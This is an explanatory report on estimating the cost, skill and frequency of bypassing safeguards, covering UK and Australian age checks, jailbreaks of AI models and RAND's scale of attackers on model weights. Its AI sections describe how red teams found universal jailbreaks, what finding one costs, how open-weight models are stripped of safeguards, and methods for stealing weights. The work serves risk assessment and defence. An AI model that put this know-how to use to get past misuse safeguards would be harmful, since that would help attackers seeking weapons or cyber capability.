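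The same problem affects the figures for VPNs. The number of daily VPN app users in the UK briefly doubled to about 1.5 million when the law took effect, then fell to 900,000 by November. BMG Research notes that nobody knows whether adults or children caused the jump. An adult who uses a VPN to avoid a face scan has bypassed the safeguard, but this doesn't cause the harm to children that the law aims to prevent.

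In the BMG survey, 26% of children had used a VPN, most often to keep their activity private, and 22% of these users said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Parents paid for 43% of the VPNs that children were using. Ofcom's own survey found that 5% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Some children may not have admitted it, but they seem to get around the checks less often with VPNs than by giving false birthdays or using sites without checks.

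American studies show much more VPN use. By 2026, 25 states had laws requiring pornography sites to check ages, and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them in June 2025, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub and some other large sites responded by shutting out everyone in those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used individual browsing records to estimate what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on leading adult sites:

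| What happened | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

People therefore kept 40 of the 50 hours spent on sites that restricted access, mostly by using VPNs. This result doesn't apply directly to British children. The figures cover hours of use by people in general, so heavy users count for more. American adults also had a stronger reason to use a VPN than British adults, who can still reach Pornhub if they prove their age.

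*Age verification and public adaptation*, a study of internet searches after the state laws, also suggests that people look for ways around age checks. Over three months, searches for a major site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. Search records can't show whether the searcher was a child or got what they wanted.

In the UK, Ofcom estimated daily visitors to 58 pornography sites. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable overall at the 17 that didn't, although ten of those 17 gained visitors. One of them grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. As with car theft, displacement seems to have been only partial. But unlike cars without immobilisers, sites without checks may not become scarcer, because anyone can start a new site.

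Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography services. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular had age checks and another ten had blocked UK visitors. Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 sites, and 73% of these sites had introduced checks or blocked UK visitors. Ofcom concludes that checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector.

### Australia's 4.7 million removed accounts

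Australian children often had no need to get around anything, because their platform never checked their age.

By mid-December 2025, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they believed belonged to children under 16. In eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she was very pleased with the preliminary results. But eSafety warned in March that the figure doesn't show whether platforms are obeying the law. It counts accounts, including unused ones, rather than children. A child who loses accounts on four platforms adds four to the total and can still use an account on a fifth.

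eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better measure. Researchers surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before or around the start of the law and again about three months later.

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
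| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among children who used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children who still had an account could give several reasons why. About half said that a platform hadn't yet asked them to prove their age, 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% said they had used a VPN, so VPNs weren't the main problem.

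eSafety had drawn on the government-sponsored Age Assurance Technology Trial when it wrote its guidance for platforms. A technology trial can measure how well a check judges people's ages, but it can't show whether platforms will ask children to take the check. This is why good trial results would not have been enough to predict the effect of the law.

Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they passed. If a face scan wrongly accepts a 14-year-old one time in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of success, or less if the scan tends to judge the same face the same way each time.

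An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. It covered slightly younger children and a different period, and parents may also have missed accounts that their children still had. The children's own answers are probably a better guide, though some children may have hidden accounts from the researchers too.

It is also unclear whether the fall will last. CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reported in August that use of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat was rising among children aged 10 to 15. Its data came from Qustodio, a parental control app, and families who install one may not be typical.

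### Accidental, casual and determined use

A child may see pornography by accident, look for it out of curiosity or make a sustained effort to find it. An age check affects these cases differently. In the invented example below, checks prevent 90% of accidental exposure, 50% of casual use and 10% of determined use in a month.

| Kind of use | Children before | Children after | Hours before | Hours after |
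|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental, one minute each | 100 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Casual, 30 minutes each | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Determined, 20 hours each | 10 | 9 | 200 | 180 |
| Total | 170 | 49 | 232 | 195 |

The number of children who see pornography falls by 71%, but the time they spend on it falls by only 16%. Supporters and critics could therefore both cite accurate figures.

In Ofcom's tracking study, one child accounted for more than half of the time that all the children spent on pornography sites, and Ofcom left this child out of most of its averages. The child visited seven sites with animated or drawn pornography on 23 of the 28 days. None of these sites had an age check, so the checks on larger sites made no difference to this child.

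The law is better suited to preventing accidental exposure. Ofcom told the BBC that its primary purpose was to stop children from easily stumbling across pornography. The ten most popular pornography sites all check ages now, so a child who follows a link to one of them should be less likely to land on an explicit video, although no study here has directly measured the reduction in accidental exposure.

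Children also come across explicit material elsewhere. In the BMG survey, about one in six children aged 13 to 17 had seen sexual content or nudity online in the previous three months. Of these, 40% had most recently come across it while scrolling and 25% by searching for it. Checks on pornography sites can do little about explicit posts in a social media feed. Social media companies have separate duties under the UK law, but Ofcom found no change in the overall share of children who encountered harmful content online.

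### Privacy, displacement and changed norms

Critics argue that the checks burden everyone, including adults and children who were never at risk. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) points out that the most common methods require people to give their name, email address, phone number or a picture of their face to a company they may never have dealt with before. More private methods exist but are less common. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may be tempted to ban VPNs and other privacy tools to make the checks harder to avoid. Such a ban would affect companies whose employees use VPNs to connect to work.

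Another concern is that children will move to less regulated places. In EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects* (2026), the Australian politician Sarah Henderson says that children risk being pushed into dangerous online spaces. The evidence for this is stronger for pornography than for social media. Some children clearly moved to pornography sites without checks. For social media, eSafety (2026) found that downloads of some alternative apps rose around 10 December, but use did not rise to match. Children did use messaging services more often, but these include ordinary services such as WhatsApp and email.

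Critics also worry about false reassurance, and the Australian survey gives this worry some support. The share of parents who didn't know about their child's social media use rose by ten percentage points. A parent who believes the law has removed a child from social media has less reason to ask what the child sees there. The survey doesn't show that the law caused the change, since children may also have become more secretive as they got older.

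Supporters can point to changed norms. Fewer Australian children now think most others their age use social media, and the share who think children without it are missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These changes could help families where nobody tries to bypass a check. But the study has no comparison group, and most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. According to EducationHQ, complaints about cyberbullying also showed no notable change in the first two months of 2026.

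The Australian government has compared its law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a law is useless if teenagers can get around it. Many teenagers get alcohol from older friends, but few people conclude that shops should sell it to ten-year-olds. The comparison is less helpful on privacy, because a shop assistant can look at a customer's face without storing a picture of it.

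A free bypass that takes only a few minutes can still put off a child who was only mildly curious, and a child who wasn't looking for the material has no reason to use it. In the expected-loss formula, the ease of a bypass matters only to the extent that more children try it and succeed. But even a law that reduces exposure may not be worth the burden it imposes. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample carried out more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025. If each took a minute, people spent over a million hours on them, in addition to any loss of privacy.

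Counts of removed accounts can't settle the question either. Meta reported 1.5 million affected teenage accounts in the Australian law's first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, but a child who opens a new account after each removal can be counted several times. Governments would learn more by tracking how many children still see the content or use the service, and how much time the heaviest users spend on it. They would also need to compare these children with similar children not covered by the law, since children's habits change from year to year even without a law.

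## AI models: the price of getting past misuse safeguards

Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini try to stop people from using them to make weapons or break into computers. Unlike a safe-maker, these companies can watch attacks as they happen and quickly change the safeguard. But an attacker needs only an account and an internet connection, and can try thousands of times.

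Large developers use several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters, usually separate AI models, check both the user's messages and the main model's output and block whatever looks dangerous. They can also redirect a request instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic, when the filters on its Claude Fable 5 model detect a cybersecurity request, an older, weaker model takes over. Developers also monitor accounts and can restrict or ban people who keep making suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, describes stricter limits for accounts the company considers high-risk.

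A *jailbreak* is a way to make a model answer a request that its safeguards should block. Someone planning a serious attack would probably need many answers over several weeks, and finding a new jailbreak for each would be slow. An attacker can reuse a *universal jailbreak* for a whole range of harmful requests, so they need to find only one. Testers therefore measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

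### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the leading models and tells their developers what it finds. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Its experts took 10 minutes to get one leading model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later.

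These times measure different things. The expert took 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model, which is close to the time needed to repeat a known attack. The seven hours for the later model are the time the team took to develop a new jailbreak. If somebody published that jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only minutes until the company fixed the weakness.

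Seven hours of an expert's time isn't expensive. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, says that UK AISI pays staff below senior level up to £145,000 a year. At that top rate and 1,700 working hours a year, seven hours cost about £600. Finding the expert is harder. The article says many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there.

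OpenAI says that it gave UK AISI's testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also let them read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, and switched off certain protections and enforcement. This access helps testers find more weaknesses for the company to fix, but an outsider with the same skill and without the access would probably take longer than they did to get past the safeguards.

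The roughly 40-fold difference also doesn't describe AI models in general. UK AISI found much less progress outside biology, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters more. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the institute says the improvement so far hasn't come mainly from smarter models recognizing when to refuse, as people once thought it might.

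In 2026 UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks the model carries out over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked, so the six-hour result applies to an earlier version. It also doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker since the seven-hour result, because that result was for biology.

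Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, far more than a lone attacker could spend. OpenAI reports that its next model, Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%. These figures appear to cover only the models' own refusals, so filters might have caught some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. The figures are also little help in estimating how long a skilled attacker would need to find a jailbreak that the tests didn't include.

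### What $58 pays for

FAR.AI, a California research nonprofit, has put a dollar price on universal jailbreaks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random, mostly from publicly known techniques, for FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard*. An experienced tester assembled another 500.

The researchers tried the candidates on 72 harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one field. To save money, they first tried every candidate on eight requests per field and dropped those that failed on more than half.

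| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

An automated grader classified the answers as successes or failures. It missed about 24% of the successes identified by human graders and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes, so the weaker models may have had more universal jailbreaks than the table shows.

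The average cost is the amount spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,650. But an attacker needs only one, and several of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would spend before finding the first:

Cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

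Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents and one candidate in 16 works. An attacker who tests 16 candidates on eight requests each, then confirms the best one on another 95 requests, makes 223 attempts and pays about $45. If most of the working candidates are near-duplicates, the attacker should expect to test more candidates before finding one that works.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for a single field other than biology costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the quick first test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stays the same under all the assumptions Timm and colleagues tried.

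The average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one field was $58. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, so FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is wrong to say that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so an attacker might have to try hundreds to find one that works. The same limit appears for biology on the two weaker models, so it seems to reflect the size of the search more than the strength of each model.

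Both figures cover only the query fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so neither is a market price. They leave out the attacker's labour, which is nearly all that UK AISI's figures measure.

Spending $14,000 doesn't guarantee success either. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong safeguards. None of its 1,500 candidates was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which UK AISI's experts had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of the difference, because FAR.AI ran its test afterwards.

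Skill made a large difference on the weaker models. About 77% of the expert's candidates were universal for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones, so an expert would need to try one or two candidates, while a random search would need about 16. On Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert did no better than chance.

### What the hours and dollars leave out

UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak, but its report doesn't estimate how long. Most people could be delayed by weeks, or might never succeed. FAR.AI's price can't be used to estimate the delay either, because a novice with a program that tests jailbreaks automatically needs much less skill than one without it.

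Both measures also leave out account bans. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and its formula has no term for a company closing the account after the first hundred. If getting a new account takes a day and a search uses up 20 accounts, the attacker spends far more time replacing accounts than running queries.

The harm a jailbreak does after its discovery depends on whether it spreads faster than the company can fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. A jailbreak posted on a forum may help thousands of people for a day, while one that its finder keeps secret helps one person, possibly for months.

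A draft severity scale from Anthropic takes account of this. It scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. The last two scores roughly match the distinction in smart card testing between repeating an attack and finding it. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work to find scores zero for ease of discovery, but gets the full score once it is public.

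Governments need such distinctions too. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5, and that Anthropic had to remove access for everyone to comply. The company has since made the model available again. Anthropic said the only evidence it received was verbal and concerned a possible narrow jailbreak. It had an interest in playing the matter down, but if its account is right, the government acted on little more than a claim that somebody could bypass the safeguards.

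Nobody outside the AI companies can count how many people try to get past the safeguards. Timm and colleagues cite reports that lone attackers, a terrorist group and state hackers have all used AI models. These cases show that some attackers are interested, but not how often they try.

An attacker refused by Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 instead, and if both could help equally well, the attacker only has to pay the lower of the two prices for getting past their safeguards. Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove these models' refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people already have. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards in the same way. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model to draft many of its harmful test requests.

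Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, but the gap is small. In UK AISI's 2026 tests, recent open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even perfect safeguards on a new closed model might therefore keep its level of cyber skill from attackers for only about half a year.

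### Whether the answers help

The value of a jailbreak depends on the answers it produces. FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. UK AISI found that its universal jailbreaks gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But UK AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that getting a model to comply doesn't show that a novice could use the information.

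AI clearly helps novices with written and computer-based biology tasks. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the AI group would have. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer.

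The results in a real laboratory were different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so the trial gives some idea of how much a successful bypass would have helped a novice.

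Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If AI had multiplied the odds of success by 4.7, as it did for written protocols, about 19 of the 77 would have succeeded. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial provided.

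These results are already old. UK AISI mentions internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and Anthropic thinks that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much a jailbreak helped a novice in 2025 than of how much one helps a trained team now.

An answer is also worth less when people can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

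### How a safety case combines these figures

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. It covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Much like the expected-loss formula, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the average chance of success and the damage per success. In this model, the chance of success grows with the time a person spends, and safeguards reduce it by using up some of that time. To measure how much time they use up, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative list of harmful requests, and records how many answers each tester has after each hour. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model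 would have a 1% chance of success after ten days' work. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice reaches that 1% after 30 days.

The developer tests bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. The main team keeps its accounts, but the developer adds a time penalty whenever a real user would have been banned. A second team tries to get new accounts to work out how long the penalty should be.

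In the invented example below, safeguards triple the time an attacker needs. The percentages are each person's chance of success.

| Time the person will spend | People per year | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.018 |

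The safeguards cut the expected number of successes the AI adds to the existing level from 0.073 a year to 0.005. If each success does $10 billion of damage, the added expected damage falls from $730 million a year to $50 million. All of the remaining $50 million comes from the one person who is prepared to spend a year on the attempt.

The red team keeps searching after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to carry out an attack, so a one-month response would be fast enough. They acknowledge that it would be too slow for harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

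The time needed to get past the safeguards is the best-supported input because a red team can measure it. Experts mostly have to estimate how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do. If 100 people a year tried instead of 10, every figure in the bottom row would be ten times as high. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally more useful than no model.

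The laboratory trial shows how wrong such estimates can be. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The AI group's actual rate was about a fifth of the predicted rate.

The simulation also assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. This is doubtful, since thefts of Kias and Hyundais rose after videos showed how to steal them. A developer could simulate more attempts after a leak, but would have little evidence for how many more.

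### Whether hours of delay matter

Critics can fairly say that seven hours is very little time for somebody planning mass murder. Participants in the laboratory trial had 156 hours in the lab, and most still failed. Another seven hours would have added less than 5%. One expert can also find a jailbreak and pass it to people who could not have found it themselves. When a single attack could kill thousands of people, even a small chance that a safeguard fails may be too high, as with nuclear sites.

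Defenders of the safeguards reply that seven hours is how long an expert takes, and few would-be attackers are experts. According to Clymer and colleagues, one simple test is whether getting past the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save. In the trial, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, which is roughly 17 to 24 hours of laboratory time. By this test, a jailbreak would save time for an expert who spent seven hours on it, but a novice who spent three weeks on it would have been faster using YouTube instead.

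OpenAI adds that severe harm requires a series of successful steps, and that its safeguards put barriers throughout. An attacker who gets past one barrier may still get stuck at the next, or attract attention. This argument is stronger for a long laboratory project than for a cyberattack that a capable model can carry out largely by itself.

UK AISI accepts that safeguards can't prevent all misuse, partly because equally capable models become cheaper to build every year. But it argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay misuse, creating an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Defenders can use those months to repair software or prepare for attacks.

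Some experts have become more optimistic about the defences. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, doubted until recently that companies could build effective safeguards against people determined to cause harm. His organisation has since found two models that withstood every jailbreak it tried.

Much of the disagreement depends on which attackers are the main danger. A few hours of delay achieves very little against a skilled group that keeps its methods secret, but the same safeguards may be enough against a much larger number of unskilled people, provided the company notices their attempts and fixes published jailbreaks quickly. Delay also helps more in fields where attackers have no easier model to turn to. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology even in the weaker models, but it found universal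 jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5 at an estimated cost of $102.

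## How to estimate and report the cost, skill and frequency of a bypass

A tester who has opened a lock, or got a forbidden answer out of an AI model, can report it in one sentence. The owner of the safeguard needs more than that to choose a response. A complete finding takes seven steps:

1. Name the attacker and what they want.
2. State what they can spend in money, time and people, how skilled they are, and what access they start with.
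3. Give the discovery cost and the repeat cost separately.
4. Give the share of attempts that succeed within that budget, and the chance of being caught.
5. Estimate how many such attempts to expect in a year.
6. List the substitutes, meaning other ways to reach the same goal and other targets that would suit the attacker as well.
7. Date the finding, say where each figure came from, and say what would change it.

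An analyst who is worried about two kinds of attacker should go through the steps once for each if the attackers differ much in capability, method or how often they act. The Open Group, an industry consortium that publishes technical standards, gives this advice in *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*.

Reports often get the cost wrong by pricing only the equipment. In Derbyshire's *Anticipating Adversary Cost* (2022), professional hackers who attack systems with the owner's permission said they consider time, money and risk. A reader also needs to know whether a price covers the first use of a method or a later one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives the example of an estimated $500,000 to buy or develop a way to take over the Chrome browser. A state that already has one can use it again for far less.

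### A ready-made scale of attackers

The same RAND report has a scale of attackers that helps with the first two steps. It covers thieves who want an AI model's *weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. The scale has five classes, which RAND calls operational capacities, each with a maximum budget for one operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Example |
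|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own attack tools and servers | Professional hacker with a low-priority target |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal gang, disgruntled employee |
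| 4 | 100, with varied skills | A year | $10 million | State resources and legal cover | Intelligence agency's standard operation |
| 5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades | Top priority of a leading state |

An insider has much less money and expertise than a gang of ten. RAND puts them in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defensive measures differ.

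RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry, and estimated how well each class of attacker could carry out 38 methods of attack. The estimates are scores from 1 to 5, and the table shows the chance of success that some of these scores represent.

| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
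| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting a spy hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

These figures assume an average technology company with ordinary security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights. An amateur with a 50% chance of tricking an employee therefore has a lower chance of stealing a model. If the theft took three such steps, each with an independent 50% chance, the amateur would complete it one time in eight.

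RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to stop the group of attackers with the same number. Level 3, for example, should probably stop a criminal gang or an insider. RAND is more cautious about level 5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses level 5 as the target for buildings that run AI models. Such a target starts from a specified attacker, as the design basis threat for nuclear plants does.

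A defence against a particular method is added at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. A score of 1 is therefore treated as infeasible, although it covers any chance of success up to 20%. Over ten independent attempts, a 2% chance per attempt gives an 18% chance of at least one success, while a 20% chance per attempt gives an 89% chance. A company that expects many attackers of one class needs to know where in the range the chance falls.

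*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes to the techniques that companies use to build better models. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on guarded servers, but an employee can give away a valuable technique in a conversation. The report lists 44 methods of attack, including six new ones such as looking over somebody's shoulder at a screen. Its experts thought that even class 1 attackers could use several of the 44, mainly because defenders make careless mistakes. A company might therefore protect its weights well against a gang but leave its techniques exposed to a hobbyist.

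Preparing for a stronger attacker than necessary is expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list on-site living quarters, travel restrictions and a ban on remote work as measures for protecting techniques at level 5, and leave each company to decide which secrets justify them. Neither RAND report estimates how often a given company should expect an attack. According to the 2024 report, leading states can carry out class 4 operations more than 100 times a year, but those operations could be aimed at anyone.

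### Estimating how often people will try

FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, breaks the question of frequency into parts that are easier to estimate. Wang, Neil and Fenton call it one of the most popular models for putting numbers on cyber risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines the parts, which fit together like this:

Attempts per year = contacts per year × chance that a contact leads to an attempt

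Successes per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

A contact happens whenever an attacker comes across the target, whether by accident, as part of a routine or by looking for it. Suppose thieves walk past an office door four times a year and try to get in on one pass in 200. That is an average of 0.02 attempts a year, or one every 50 years. If three in four attempts succeed, a theft will happen about once every 67 years on average.

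According to the taxonomy, whether a human attacker acts depends on the expected value, the effort and the risk of getting caught, much as in the formula for whether an attempt is worthwhile.

FAIR offers two ways to estimate an attacker's chance of success. The analyst can divide successes by attempts, if there are records of both. Otherwise, the analyst ranks attackers by ability and estimates what percentage the safeguard would resist. A lock that resists the weakest 80% fails against one attacker in five, if the people who attack it are typical of those ranked. But nobody has actually ranked all burglars by ability, so a direct test is usually better evidence than a percentile.

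With good incident records, the analyst can count attempts instead of estimating contacts. Such records work best for common attacks that leave traces and worst for skilled spies, because most of the advanced groups RAND discusses go undetected for years. Many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

Where records are missing, estimates have to come from expert judgement. The Open Group asks for a range that the expert thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. People tend to start from a guess and stay near it, so they should begin with an absurdly wide range and narrow it until they have a reason to stop.

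An expert can check a 90% range by choosing between two imaginary bets, each with a $1,000 prize. The first pays if the true value falls inside the range, and the second pays if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. An expert who prefers to bet on the range has probably made it too wide.

Splitting a question into parts also helps. The Open Group's example is estimating how many plays Shakespeare wrote. Someone might guess that he worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. That range is wider than it needs to be, because the total reaches 10 or 90 only if both numbers are at their lowest or both at their highest. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from each range, multiplies each pair, and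 finds the range that contains 90% of the results.

Experts should also write down their estimates before they meet, so that a confident speaker doesn't sway everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sent worksheets to their 20 experts two weeks before a workshop.

### What a red team's result proves

If a red team succeeds, the time and money it spent are an upper limit on what the bypass requires, at least for people with the same skill and knowledge. If it fails, it has established only a lower limit. A team that gives up after 40 hours has shown that it would need more than 40 hours, which could mean 41 or 4,000, and another team might know a trick that takes ten minutes.

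Repeated trials say more. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%. For more than about 20 trials, it is close to 3/n:

| Trials, all failures | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

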